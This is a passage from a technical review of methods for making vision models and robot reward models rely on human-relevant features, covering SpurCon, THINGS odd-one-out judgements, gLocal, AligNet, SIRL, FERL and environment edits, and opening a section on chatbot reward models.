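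SpurCon then trains a small additional network that pulls images with the same diagnosis together and pushes images with different diagnoses apart. It gives the largest weight, 4, to pairs from the same patient that share a diagnosis but differ in the misleading feature, such as X-rays with and without a tube. These are close to natural counterfactual pairs. Same-diagnosis pairs get a weight of 2 if they come from one patient and also share the feature, and 1 if they come from different patients.

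The table compares worst-group accuracy with that of two simple classifiers that use the same existing image network. The second uses the inferred labels to give rare groups more weight.

| Method | Waterbirds | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 58.1% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Simple classifier, reweighted | 79.4% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| SpurCon | 87.1% | 73.0% | 65.0% |

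On the medical images, most of the improvement came from reweighting with the 40 expert labels, and the pairs added only 2.0 and 6.4 points. Errors in the inferred labels could cancel the gain from the pairs. When Nadir and colleagues corrupted 20% of these labels for the skin lesion images, SpurCon scored 54.7%, below the reweighted classifier with uncorrupted labels.

The simple classifier's 0.0% worst-group accuracy on skin lesions is also weak evidence that it relied on rulers. Only 1.8% of the test lesions are malignant, so a classifier that labels every lesion benign would score 98.2% on average and 0% in the worst group, the same as the simple classifier. The simple classifier ranked lesions by risk slightly better than SpurCon, with an AUC of 0.863 against 0.848. Much of SpurCon's gain in worst-group accuracy may therefore come from labelling more lesions malignant rather than from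 relying less on the ruler.

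## Odd-one-out judgements of everyday objects

The methods so far began with a particular task, such as telling malignant lesions from benign ones, and relied on someone's knowledge of it. People can also make odd-one-out judgements with no task or suspect feature in mind. For the THINGS database, 12,340 online participants made 4.7 million such judgements. Each time, they saw photographs of three everyday objects, such as a dog, a horse and a spoon, and picked the odd one out without being told what should make objects alike.

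The judgements cover 1,854 objects, with one photograph of each. These objects form about 1.06 billion different triplets, so participants saw fewer than 0.5% of them, and normally only one person judged a given triplet. People also often disagree. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) looked at 1,000 triplets, each judged by 30 people. The most common choice among the others predicted a person's choice only 67.8% of the time. That is about the best any model could do, while guessing would score 33%.

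To compare a network with these choices, researchers calculate the similarity $S$ of each pair of images from the network's representation. They treat the third image as the odd one out if the other two are the most similar pair. The probability that a person sees images $i$ and $j$ as the closest pair is modelled with a *softmax*:

$$p(\{i,j\})=\frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}}+e^{S_{ik}}+e^{S_{jk}}}$$

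Suppose the similarities are 0.8 for dog and horse, 0.3 for dog and spoon, and 0.2 for horse and spoon. The probability that the spoon is the odd one out is then $2.23/(2.23+1.35+1.22)=0.46$. If a participant picked the spoon, the loss is $-\ln 0.46\approx0.77$, and training can lower it by moving the dog and the horse closer together.

### Correcting the broad structure without losing the detail

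Ordinary training does little to control how a network arranges broad categories. A classifier has to separate tabby cats from every other class, but it can do this just as well if its representation places tabbies closer to raccoons than to other cats. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) uses the THINGS choices to correct this arrangement. It leaves the network unchanged and transforms its representation $x$ into $Wx+b$, where $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a vector.

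The simplest version picks $W$ and $b$ to make the human choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large entries in $W$. For one version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, this raised odd-one-out accuracy on new objects from 46.7% to 60.1%. But it also disrupted the finer detail of the network's representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that only 12.2% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs kept the same nearest neighbour after the change.

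For example, suppose one number in the representation separates animals from tools and another separates breeds of cat. When triplets are drawn from random objects with one photograph of each, hardly any depend on the second number. Shrinking its weight therefore barely changes the predicted choices but reduces the penalty, so the fitted $W$ places all the cats close together.

The *gLocal* method (for "global" and "local") adds two safeguards:

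$$\min_{W,b}\;(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{global}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{local}}+\lambda\,\|W-\gamma I\|^2$$

$L_{\text{global}}$ is the average loss on the human choices. The last term pulls $W$ towards a multiple of the identity matrix $I$, which would rescale every number equally and so leave the arrangement unchanged. For the local loss, the method goes through $m$ ImageNet photographs and turns each one's similarities to all the others into probabilities. It does this with the original representation, giving $p^*_{ij}$, and with the changed one, giving $p^\dagger_{ij}$:

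$$L_{\text{local}}=-\frac{1}{m^2-m}\sum_{i\neq j}p^*_{ij}\log p^\dagger_{ij}$$

Close neighbours have the highest probabilities, so the local loss heavily penalises separating them. With both safeguards, 76.3% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour. The pull towards the identity matrix was mostly responsible, since 73.7% kept theirs without the local loss. Odd-one-out accuracy fell only slightly, from 60.13% to 60.05%.

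### Learning from five examples

Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested whether the new representation was more useful. They gave a simple classifier five labelled examples per class and averaged its accuracy over several datasets.

| Network | Original | Fitted to judgements only | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller network | 53.1% | 41.2% | 55.0% |
| CLIP, larger network | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
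| Larger network, more training images | 71.1% | 50.7% | 72.3% |

Fitting the judgements alone thus cost 12 to 20 points, even though it matched people's choices slightly better than gLocal did.

The gains from gLocal were largest under distribution shift. Two of the datasets, Entity-13 and Entity-30, come from BREEDS, a set of benchmarks that divides broad classes into subclasses and uses different subclasses for training and testing. For example, a model might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles as dogs. On Entity-13, gLocal raised the larger CLIP network's accuracy from 65.3% to 71.9%.

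It also helped with anomaly detection, in which a model sees examples of one class and must flag anything else. In one test with unfamiliar subclasses, the larger network's AUC rose from 0.737 to 0.871. For a similar network trained on other data, the AUC rose only from 0.911 to 0.927. On Living-17, another BREEDS dataset, the smaller network's AUC fell from 0.946 to 0.933.

The benefit was small or absent on tasks that depended on fine distinctions. Two CLIP networks trained on a public collection of captioned images became slightly worse at recognising textures and 100 kinds of object. Networks trained only on ImageNet improved on Entity-13 and Entity-30, but hardly changed on the other few-shot tasks and did not improve at anomaly detection. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks may lack the concepts people use to organise objects, in which case no linear transformation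 could bring them out.

A control replaced every human choice with one of the two objects the person had not picked. Fitting these choices either changed nothing or made performance much worse. This shows that not just any odd-one-out data helps, though deliberately wrong answers are an easy control to beat.

### AligNet

A linear transformation can only rearrange what a network has already learned. Changing the network itself takes more data, and fine-tuning directly on THINGS usually made networks worse than before at learning ImageNet classes from one example. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, therefore generate judgements with a model. Their method, *AligNet*, has three steps:

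1. They fit a *teacher* to the THINGS choices with a linear transformation. The teacher is a version of SigLIP, which learned from images and text like CLIP. Its odd-one-out accuracy rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. They group the ImageNet training photographs by the teacher's representation. They then draw 10 million triplets, each with two photographs from one group and one from another, and the teacher gives the probability of each possible choice.
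3. They fine-tune other networks, the *students*, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original parameters.

The probabilities carry more information than a single choice. In the earlier example, the student would have to reproduce 0.46, 0.28 and 0.25 rather than just "spoon". The teacher also learns from probabilities, which come from a separate statistical model that estimates how divided people would be about each THINGS triplet.

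To check the result on new judgements, the researchers collected a dataset called Levels from 473 people. When the three images came from quite different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority on 35% to 57% of triplets. After AligNet, they agreed on 66% to 69%, which was more often than an individual participant agreed with the majority of the others (62%).

One of the original networks placed lizards close to certain plants and fruits because the photographs had similar spurious features (textures, colours or backgrounds). After AligNet, the network placed lizards close to other animals.

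Google DeepMind (2025) highlighted the work's improvements in robustness when it announced the publication in *Nature* in November 2025. AligNet improved accuracy for every network on all four BREEDS benchmarks. It also improved accuracy for every network in the main comparison on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, by 5.6 percentage points on average and by up to 9.5. The average gain was smaller on images with noise, blur and similar damage (1.8 points) and on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other depictions of objects (1.4 points).

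SigLIP networks became slightly worse on the last two tests. SigLIP2, a stronger successor, gained little or nothing on the ImageNet robustness tests and sometimes lost accuracy. On BREEDS, too, networks that started out better gained less. AligNet may therefore help less as ordinary training improves.

The choice of original network can also matter much more than the human judgements. An ImageNet-trained network scored 15.2% on ImageNet-A after AligNet, compared with 11.3% for an ordinary network of the same design. SigLIP with AligNet scored 37%, but CLIP scored 50% without alignment. These comparisons are rough because the figures for networks without AligNet come from another group's survey.

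### How much of the gain comes from people?

AligNet's students learn from a strong teacher, so they might improve even without human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by generating the triplets with a teacher that had not been fitted to human judgements. In classification from one example per class, the students still achieved most of the improvement, which therefore came from the teacher and the way they learned from it. Fitting the teacher to the human data added a small gain in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset.

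They think human judgements matter more on BREEDS, because some students outperformed their teacher there. This is weak evidence, since the grouped triplets might also help students regardless of which judgements the teacher learned from. Repeating the BREEDS tests with the unfitted teacher would be a more direct test.

Grouped triplets worked much better than random ones for classification from one example. Grouping by ImageNet's labels worked as well as grouping by the teacher's representation, so the method can use ordinary class labels for grouping.

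Another negative result concerns how people learn. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023), 91 people had to learn a rule for sorting THINGS images, such as metallic against non-metallic, and 82 had to learn which images earned rewards. The study then tested how well the representations of 86 networks predicted each choice. Neither gLocal nor two other methods for making networks more human-like consistently improved the predictions, even though gLocal had learned from judgements of the same objects. On average, gLocal did make the networks more accurate at the tasks, so a representation can become more useful without predicting people's choices better.

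A good fit to odd-one-out judgements is also weaker evidence of a shared representation than it seems. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 networks to the THINGS judgements and used each in turn to generate artificial choices. They then refitted all 20 from scratch to each set of choices. The network that had produced the choices should have predicted them best, but even with 4.2 million training triplets it did so less than 80% of the time. A flexible transformation can make one network reproduce another's choices, and it could presumably also make a network reproduce people's choices while the network relies on different features.

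### A comparison of 491 networks

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 existing networks, without changing them, with over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. Their theory predicts that networks very similar to people and networks very different from people will both learn well from few examples, and that networks in between will do worst.

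In the theory, a teacher describes a new object to a student through comparisons, such as "closer to a cat than to a car". The student's own representation gives the opposite answer for a share $\varepsilon$ of such comparisons. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is

$$C(\varepsilon)=1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

and the number of answers the student needs is proportional to $1/C$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with perfect agreement. At $\varepsilon=0.4$ it needs about 34 times as many, and at $\varepsilon=0.5$ the answers are useless. But at $\varepsilon=0.9$ the factor is 1.9 again, because the student can reverse every answer.

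The networks followed this pattern in the robustness tests and when they learned to classify 100 kinds of object from a few examples each. The table gives the average accuracy of five networks at each level of agreement with people, measured by the correlation between the networks' similarity scores and human ones.

| Test | Highest agreement | Average agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
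| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These differences look very large, but each figure comes from only five networks. Across all 491 networks, after adjusting for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the correlation between distance from average agreement and accuracy on the three tests was only 0.15 to 0.24. For learning from one example per class, distance from average agreement explained about 20% of the variation between networks. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images people had judged.

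The theory may not be the right explanation for how the networks that agree least with people performed. It predicts the worst performance when a network agrees with people on half of the comparisons, but the middle group in the experiment has average agreement, which may not be half. For the theory to apply, the least human-like networks would have to disagree with people on most comparisons, and a classifier would have to learn that reversing their judgements helps. A simpler explanation may be that the result partly reflects how one type of network, BEiT, learns, since all the BEiT networks had very low agreement and learned well from few examples.

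Training data could also explain some of the success of the models that agree most with people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet raised both agreement with people and few-shot accuracy. According to *Human alignment of neural network representations*, the data and the training objective affect agreement much more than a network's size or design. Experiments like those with gLocal and AligNet, which compare the same network before and after aligning it with human judgements, are better evidence that the judgements themselves help.

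### Fewer shortcuts or better categories?

Higher accuracy under distribution shift could mean that a network has stopped relying on particular spurious features, or that it represents categories better in general. If the network represents all dogs similarly, a classifier trained on Dalmatians will recognise poodles more easily, whether or not it uses the grass behind them.

The BREEDS results fit the second explanation well. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained one network from scratch on only AligNet's generated triplets. It did as well as networks pretrained on large image collections on Entity-13 and Entity-30, but far worse than them on the ImageNet robustness tests. BREEDS therefore seems to measure much the same knowledge of broad categories that a network learns from the triplets.

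Broad categories may also explain much of the agreement with people. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into only 2 to 64 broad classes matched the THINGS judgements better than any other networks in the comparison.

THINGS contains little direct information about backgrounds. Given a husky on snow, a husky on grass and a wolf on snow, someone who picked the wolf as the odd one out would be treating the kind of animal as more important than the snow. But THINGS has only one photograph of each object, so no participant compared the same object in two settings. AligNet's generated triplets can include two photographs of one ImageNet class, but the answers come from a teacher model whose human data had no such comparisons.

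The judgements could even strengthen some misleading associations. The gLocal transformation moved representations of food and drink closer together, although they are different categories. If people also group ducks with boats because both belong on water, fitting a model to their choices might make water a stronger cue for "duck".

Some evidence besides the lizards supports the first explanation. The researchers looked for pairs of photographs from the same class on which the fitted and unfitted versions of AligNet differed most. The unfitted version seemed to give more weight to superficial differences such as colour and style. In a follow-up experiment, every participant's judgements matched those of the fitted version more often. These results suggest that fitting changed which features count, but they do not test whether a classifier would use colour when colour predicted the label.

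A more direct test would train separate classifiers on the original and altered representations, using data with a known spurious feature. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tests a different method this way, using Waterbirds, a skewed version of CelebA and a set of small images with a different colour tint for each class. The cue-conflict images that Geirhos and colleagues used to compare shape with texture would be another option.

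However, ordinary Waterbirds may be too easy for current networks. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped it from an evaluation because the three networks tested (DINOv2, a vision transformer and SigLIP) did not seem to pick up the correlation between bird type and background. AligNet's students include networks of all three types, so a student's high score could just mean that it would not have relied on the background even without alignment.

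*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a harder version, in which every bird in the training images has the matching background. The labels don't distinguish between relying on the bird and relying on the background, so the result depends on the representation. Accuracy should rise mainly on test images with a mismatched background if human judgements reduced a classifier's reliance on the background, but it might rise on the matching images too if they just made birds easier to recognise.

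Mistakes could provide further evidence on whether fitting human judgements makes networks rely on the same features as people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people's errors with networks' errors on distorted pictures of objects. People's errors matched one another's better than any network's errors matched people's. If fitting human judgements does make networks rely on the same features, it should narrow this gap, especially on pictures that people find difficult.

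### Similar in what respect?

Three objects can have more than one reasonable odd one out. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar means little until you say in what respect. At an airport, for example, a pilot may compare suitcases by weight, while passengers compare them by owner and destination.

The available alternatives also affect which item people judge most similar, as Amos Tversky showed in *Features of Similarity* (1977). When people chose the country most similar to Austria, they usually picked Sweden if the other options were Poland and Hungary, but Hungary if the other options were Sweden and Norway. In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), Medin, Goldstone and Gentner replied to Goodman that this flexibility has limits, because comparing two things helps determine which respects people consider.

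Participants in THINGS had to decide for themselves in what respect to compare the objects. With three random objects, the obvious choice is usually what kind of thing each one is, which also suits a classifier of everyday objects. Those judgements would be a poor guide for a model that has to identify the season from a photograph, which should rely on snow rather than on which animal is pictured. Asking about the similarity of something narrower, such as robot movements, reduces this problem, but someone still has to choose the subject. A single representation fitted to THINGS also averages over the different respects in which people compared the objects. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their AligNet models ignore context and that people's representations may differ between individuals and cultures.

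Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, let the similarity of two images depend on a third. Given pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, a model without context picks the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. But when the pictures appear next to one of a deer, people pick the canoe, because the dog and the cart both involve animals.

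Their model calculates the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ as

$$s_{ij\mid c}=\tilde x_i^{\top}A_c\,\tilde x_j,\qquad A_c=B_c^{\top}B_c$$

where $\tilde x$ is an image's representation after a fixed transformation and a small network computes the matrix $B_c$ from the context image. Suppose the representation has one number for "animal" and one for "vehicle", so that the dog is $(1,0)$, the canoe $(0,1)$ and the cart $(0.6,0.8)$. Without context, $A_c$ is the identity matrix. The cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer doubles the weight of the animal number and halves that of the vehicle number, the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, and the canoe is the odd one out.

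The table gives the share of triplets on which each model agreed with the human answer. ViT is a standard network trained on labelled images.

| Network | Unchanged | With a fixed transformation | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT after AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context added 8 to 10 points for all four networks, including those that AligNet had already made more human-like. For SigLIP, AligNet made almost no difference once the model used context, whereas for ViT it still added 13 points.

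Born and colleagues derived the human answers from an earlier study rather than asking people to compare three images next to a fourth. Participants in that study saw one central image and picked the two most similar to it from eight others. Each triplet consists of the two images a participant picked and one they did not, which counts as the odd one out. Born and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes two images similar to the central image are also similar to each other.

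It also allows a shortcut, because a model could reject the image least like the deer without changing how it compares the dog and the cart. The formula can express this rule. If $B_c$ is a single row $b$ that measures resemblance to the deer, the similarity becomes $(b\cdot\tilde x_i)(b\cdot\tilde x_j)$, which is highest for the two images most like the deer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model's access to the image that participants were matching. Asking people to judge the same three pictures with and without the deer would show how much the context changes their choices.

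## Similarity questions about robot movements

People can also teach a robot by comparing its movements, usually by choosing which of two they prefer. Their answers train a *reward model*, which scores each movement, and the robot then looks for movements with high scores. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated over 52,000 preferences per task from a known "true" reward, so they could check what each robot had learned.

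| Task | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most of the example movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a low *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a short distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the model gave high scores for moving the spoon behind the person's head. A robot trained on this model scored 277 on average under it, compared with 124 for a robot trained on the true reward, so the fault was in the learned reward and not in how well the robot optimised it.

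A robot can thus cause a distribution shift itself, because the movements with the highest scores may be unlike any in the training data.

### Which two movements are most alike?

In *SIRL* (short for similarity-based implicit representation learning), Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose asking people about similarity before asking about preferences. A person watches three movements and picks the two most alike, much as participants in THINGS picked the odd one out. The robot learns a representation from these answers and later uses it to learn what each person wants.

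One example is a home robot that carries a mug of coffee. Its owner may want it to stay close to the table, so that a favourite mug survives a fall, or to stay high when steam from a meal interferes with the robot's perception. The robot should keep a full mug away from the laptop, but it can carry an espresso near it. The owner's preferences change from day to day, but they depend on the same features (height above the table and distance from the laptop). An answer to a similarity question should reflect all of these features, while a preference answer reveals only those that matter that day.

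Let $\phi(\xi)$ be the representation of movement $\xi$, and let $d$ be the squared distance between two representations. The *triplet loss* compares an anchor $A$ with a similar movement $P$ and a different one $N$:

$$L(A,P,N)=\max\big(d(A,P)-d(A,N)+\alpha,\;0\big)$$

The margin $\alpha$ sets how much farther the different movement should be from the anchor than the similar one. If the anchor is 0.5 from the similar movement and 0.9 from the different one, and the margin is 1, the loss is $0.5-0.9+1=0.6$. The similar movement is already closer, but the loss is positive because the gap of 0.4 is smaller than the margin. If the similar movement stays at 0.5, the loss is zero once the different one is at 1.5 or more, and this triplet stops affecting training.

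Either of the two similar movements could be the anchor, so SIRL adds the losses for both. If the second similar movement is 1.7 away from the different movement, its loss is zero and the total remains 0.6. The margin also rules out the trivial solution of giving every movement the same representation, since the loss would then be 1 for each anchor.

Suppose two movements stay far from the laptop, one curving left and the other right, while a third also curves left but passes over the laptop. If someone picks the first two as most alike, the network is trained to place their representations close together, even though the paths look different, and to move the third away from the first, even though both curve left. With enough answers like this, the network can lower its loss by discarding the direction of the curve and keeping the distance from the laptop.

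To learn one person's preferences, the robot then keeps $\phi$ fixed and trains a second network $R$ that scores movements from their representations. The model assumes that the person prefers movement $A$ to movement $B$ with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(\phi(A))}}{e^{R(\phi(A))}+e^{R(\phi(B))}}$$

For example, scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73. Training adjusts $R$ to make the person's choices as probable as possible. Because $R$ takes only the representation as input, it cannot use a spurious feature that $\phi$ has discarded.

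### Simulated answers

Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL with simulated people in two environments, each with four true features. One was a five-by-five grid with two obstacles and a laptop, where the features were the distances to these three objects and the angle of the robot's cup. The other was a robot arm at a table, where the features were the height above the table, whether the cup was upright, the horizontal distance from a laptop, and the distance from a person, with more weight on the space in front of them. Each arm movement consisted of 2,037 numbers, from which the robot had to learn the four features.

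The simulated person answered between 100 and 1,000 similarity questions by computing the four features and choosing the two movements with the closest values. SIRL competed with four other ways of getting a representation:

- a *variational autoencoder*, which learns to compress and reconstruct movements without any human answers;
- training on the preferences of 10 or 50 simulated people with different rewards;
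- training on the preferences of one ideal person who gave all four features equal weight;
- a random representation, from a network with no training.

The preference methods received as many answers as SIRL. *Feature prediction error* measured how well a linear formula recovered the four true features from each representation. *Test preference accuracy* measured how well a reward model built on the representation predicted the choices of 20 new simulated people after learning from 10 to 190 of each person's preferences.

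With 1,000 questions, SIRL did best on both measures in both environments, though with only 100 it had no advantage in preference accuracy on the arm. Representations trained on other people's preferences often did worse than a random one. Every method except SIRL could keep adjusting its representation while it learned a new person's reward, so the random baseline amounted to learning each reward from scratch. Bobu and colleagues suggest that training on other people's preferences teaches features that merely correlate with those preferences, and that starting from a wrong bias makes learning harder than starting from none.

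These tests favoured SIRL. The simulated person never made a mistake and judged similarity by exactly the four features that the researchers later tried to recover. A similarity question also has three possible answers and a preference question only two, so answers to similarity questions can provide up to 58% more information than answers to the same number of preference questions.

### Ten people and two features

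For the user study, Bobu and colleagues recruited ten people, most with a technical background, and reduced the arm's features to two: height above the table and distance from the laptop. Participants could replay each simulated movement and turn the view. Each answered 100 similarity questions, and the researchers trained one shared representation on all 1,000 answers. Each participant then answered 100 preference questions about an assigned scenario, such as one where smoke in the kitchen meant the robot should stay high above the table.

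The SIRL representation was twice as good as a random one at predicting the two features. It also led to more accurate reward models, but this gain was much smaller than in the simulations. The gain was almost the same when the researchers left a participant's similarity answers out of training ($p=0.043$ for the comparison with the random representation). One group's answers can therefore help a robot learn a new person's preferences, at least when everybody has heard about the same two features.

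Bobu and colleagues described both features to the participants before the first question, and they acknowledge that they almost "engineered" the participants' internal representation. The study therefore tested whether people can convey two features they have been told about by answering similarity questions, but not whether their answers would reveal a feature that nobody had mentioned. The researchers would like to repeat it with people who already own a robot and know what they care about.

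Some participants struggled when both features changed at once. If one pair of movements matches in height and another in distance from the laptop, the answer depends on which feature matters more, which may depend on the task the person has in mind. Similarity judgements of objects also depend on context. Preference questions have this difficulty too, so Bobu and colleagues suggest improving the representation in stages and choosing each new question according to the features learned so far.

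The display also caused errors. It showed a three-dimensional scene on a flat screen, and some people judged the same movements differently from different viewpoints.

### Triplets from other behaviour

Answering similarity questions also takes effort that doesn't benefit the person doing it. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) gets its triplets from something people want to do anyway. In the study, 25 participants could browse thousands of videos, sounds and head movements to customise a small household robot. Whenever someone tried some of the options on a page and ignored the rest, the method formed triplets of two tried options and one ignored option, or one tried and two ignored, and applied the same two-anchor triplet loss.

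Each such action took about 9 seconds, compared with 27 for answering a question about which of three options was best. The researchers asked 42 other people to rank robot behaviours. In 13 of 15 comparisons, a representation trained on the browsing data was the best for learning these people's preferences with a simple linear model. With a more flexible model, however, a random network tied for first on head movements. The study did not include SIRL's questions as a baseline, so it cannot show which source of triplets is better. The browsing triplets are cruder than SIRL's, since they treat any two ignored sounds as alike even if one was too loud and the other too cheerful.

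Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, derive triplets from preferences. If a person ranks three videos of a robot, the method assumes that the second-ranked video is more like the first than the third is. With only 20 real rankings per task, one-fifth of the usual number, they taught a robot arm tasks such as picking up a bag of crisps by its edges without crushing them. But deriving triplets this way ties the representation to one preference, which SIRL's questions were meant to avoid. For example, a video of the robot dropping the bag and one of it crushing the bag may both rank low, but for different reasons.

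### Teaching one feature at a time

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) groups similarity questions with *feature traces*, because both teach a representation instead of a reward. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues introduced feature traces in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL, 2021) to teach robots features they are missing. For example, if a person pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop and none of the robot's features can explain the push, the robot prompts the person for traces. The person places the arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance seems safe.

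The method assumes that the feature never increases along a trace, so every pair of points on the trace provides a comparison. A trace of 39 points (the average in one experiment) yields 741 comparisons. The loss uses the same formula as the one for preferences, with the feature's value in place of the reward. It also pushes the feature to start at the same high value and end at the same low value in every trace.

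Twelve novices taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were far closer to the experts' than to random ones. When a robot lacked only one feature, a reward built on a novice's version of it was more accurate than one learned directly from expert demonstrations. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) later found in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that this advantage disappeared when the robot had to learn the whole reward from novices' features. The comparison put the novices at a disadvantage, because they used a simulator while the experts had demonstrated on a real arm.

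Providing ten traces per feature is much less work than answering 1,000 similarity questions, but the person has to know what the feature is and be able to vary it deliberately. Bobu and colleagues say that comfort, for example, is too abstract to teach this way. They told participants which features to teach, as in the SIRL study.

Even an expert's traces did not always prevent spurious correlations. A full description of the arm and the objects took 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and the network often learned accidental relations among them. The researchers cut the description to 36 numbers, but for some features they still had to train on positions alone or orientations alone. An automatic rule picked the right group about 85% of the time. Otherwise a person would have to say which group mattered, and so provide more prior knowledge than the traces alone.

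### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

If the laptop never moves, "far from the laptop" and "far from this part of the table" describe the same movements. In SIRL's grid environment, the network received nine positions and an angle, but not the laptop's location, so no number of similarity answers could have taught it to distinguish the two. FERL's experts had to record traces with the laptop in several places to teach a feature that would still work when the laptop was somewhere new.

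*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu et al., 2023) considers a robot that learned a feature while a vase stood on top of a laptop. If the laptop later moves and the vase stays, it is unclear which object the feature belongs to. When a person pushes the robot's arm near the laptop's new position, the method shifts the original and corrected paths back to where the laptop used to be and checks whether a known feature would explain the push there. In a simulated test with both objects, the push lowered the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6 and left the vase feature at zero, so the robot moved the laptop feature to the new position. The method works only if the person corrects one feature at a time.

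In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let a person correct a robot by moving objects in the scene, such as a laptop, instead of the robot's arm. Dragging the arm away from the laptop also changes the arm's posture, the length of its path and its distance from everything else on the table, and any of these could be the reason for the correction. In an *environment edit*, the robot repeats exactly the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable, so only the object that moved can explain the difference. The scenes before and after the edit are therefore close to a counterfactual pair, like the film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' editors rewrote.

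In the most informative test, a cup stood next to the laptop, and the robot had to avoid only the laptop. Moving the arm away from one also moved it away from the other. With these robot traces, no model learned that only the laptop mattered, and all of them assigned a high cost to the area where the two objects had first stood. When the laptop moved in the traces and the cup stayed in place, one model learned a cost close to the correct one.

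This *relational* model describes each object by its type, its properties and its position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop ten centimetres to the left changes the model's input in the same way as moving the hand ten centimetres to the right. FERL's original network could not connect the cost to the laptop even with the edits, and two models that had to learn the relations between objects marked too wide an area as costly. Success therefore required both the edits and a model designed on the assumption that relative position matters.

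Ngui and colleagues produced all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study, so it is unclear whether other people would make such clean edits. People also need to know that the laptop is the problem before they can choose to move it and not the cup. The method helps them express that knowledge precisely, but it doesn't help them notice a feature they have overlooked.

### Giving the reason in words

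People can also state the reason for their preference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that always sees a large red box next to a small blue one and learns that people prefer it to pick up the red one. A reason such as "because it picks up the large box" distinguishes size from colour. The method turns this sentence into a direction in the representation and trains the reward model so that differences along that direction account for the preference. This is roughly the reverse of P-ClArC, which removes the direction of an unwanted feature. With the colours swapped, the method predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the alternatives.

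A language model can do part of this work. In *Masked IRL* (2025), given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", it marks the relevant parts of the robot's input, in this case the positions of the hand and the laptop. Training then makes the reward ignore the rest.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot itself asks about features it is uncertain about. The method measures how much each feature varies across a person's demonstrations. If the cup is always upright but its distance from the laptop varies widely, the person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot says, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. These questions led to more accurate rewards than random questions did, and in a study with a real robot arm,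 people gave more informative demonstrations after hearing them. But the robot can only ask about features on a list that a designer or a language model has drawn up beforehand.

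## Reward models that mistake length and style for quality

Chatbots learn from comparisons much as the robots in the previous section did. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, a reward model learns from many such choices to score answers, and a language model then trains to produce answers with high scores. The Bradley-Terry formula, already used in the robot experiments, depends only on the difference between the scores $r(x,y)$ of two answers to prompt $x$:

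$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

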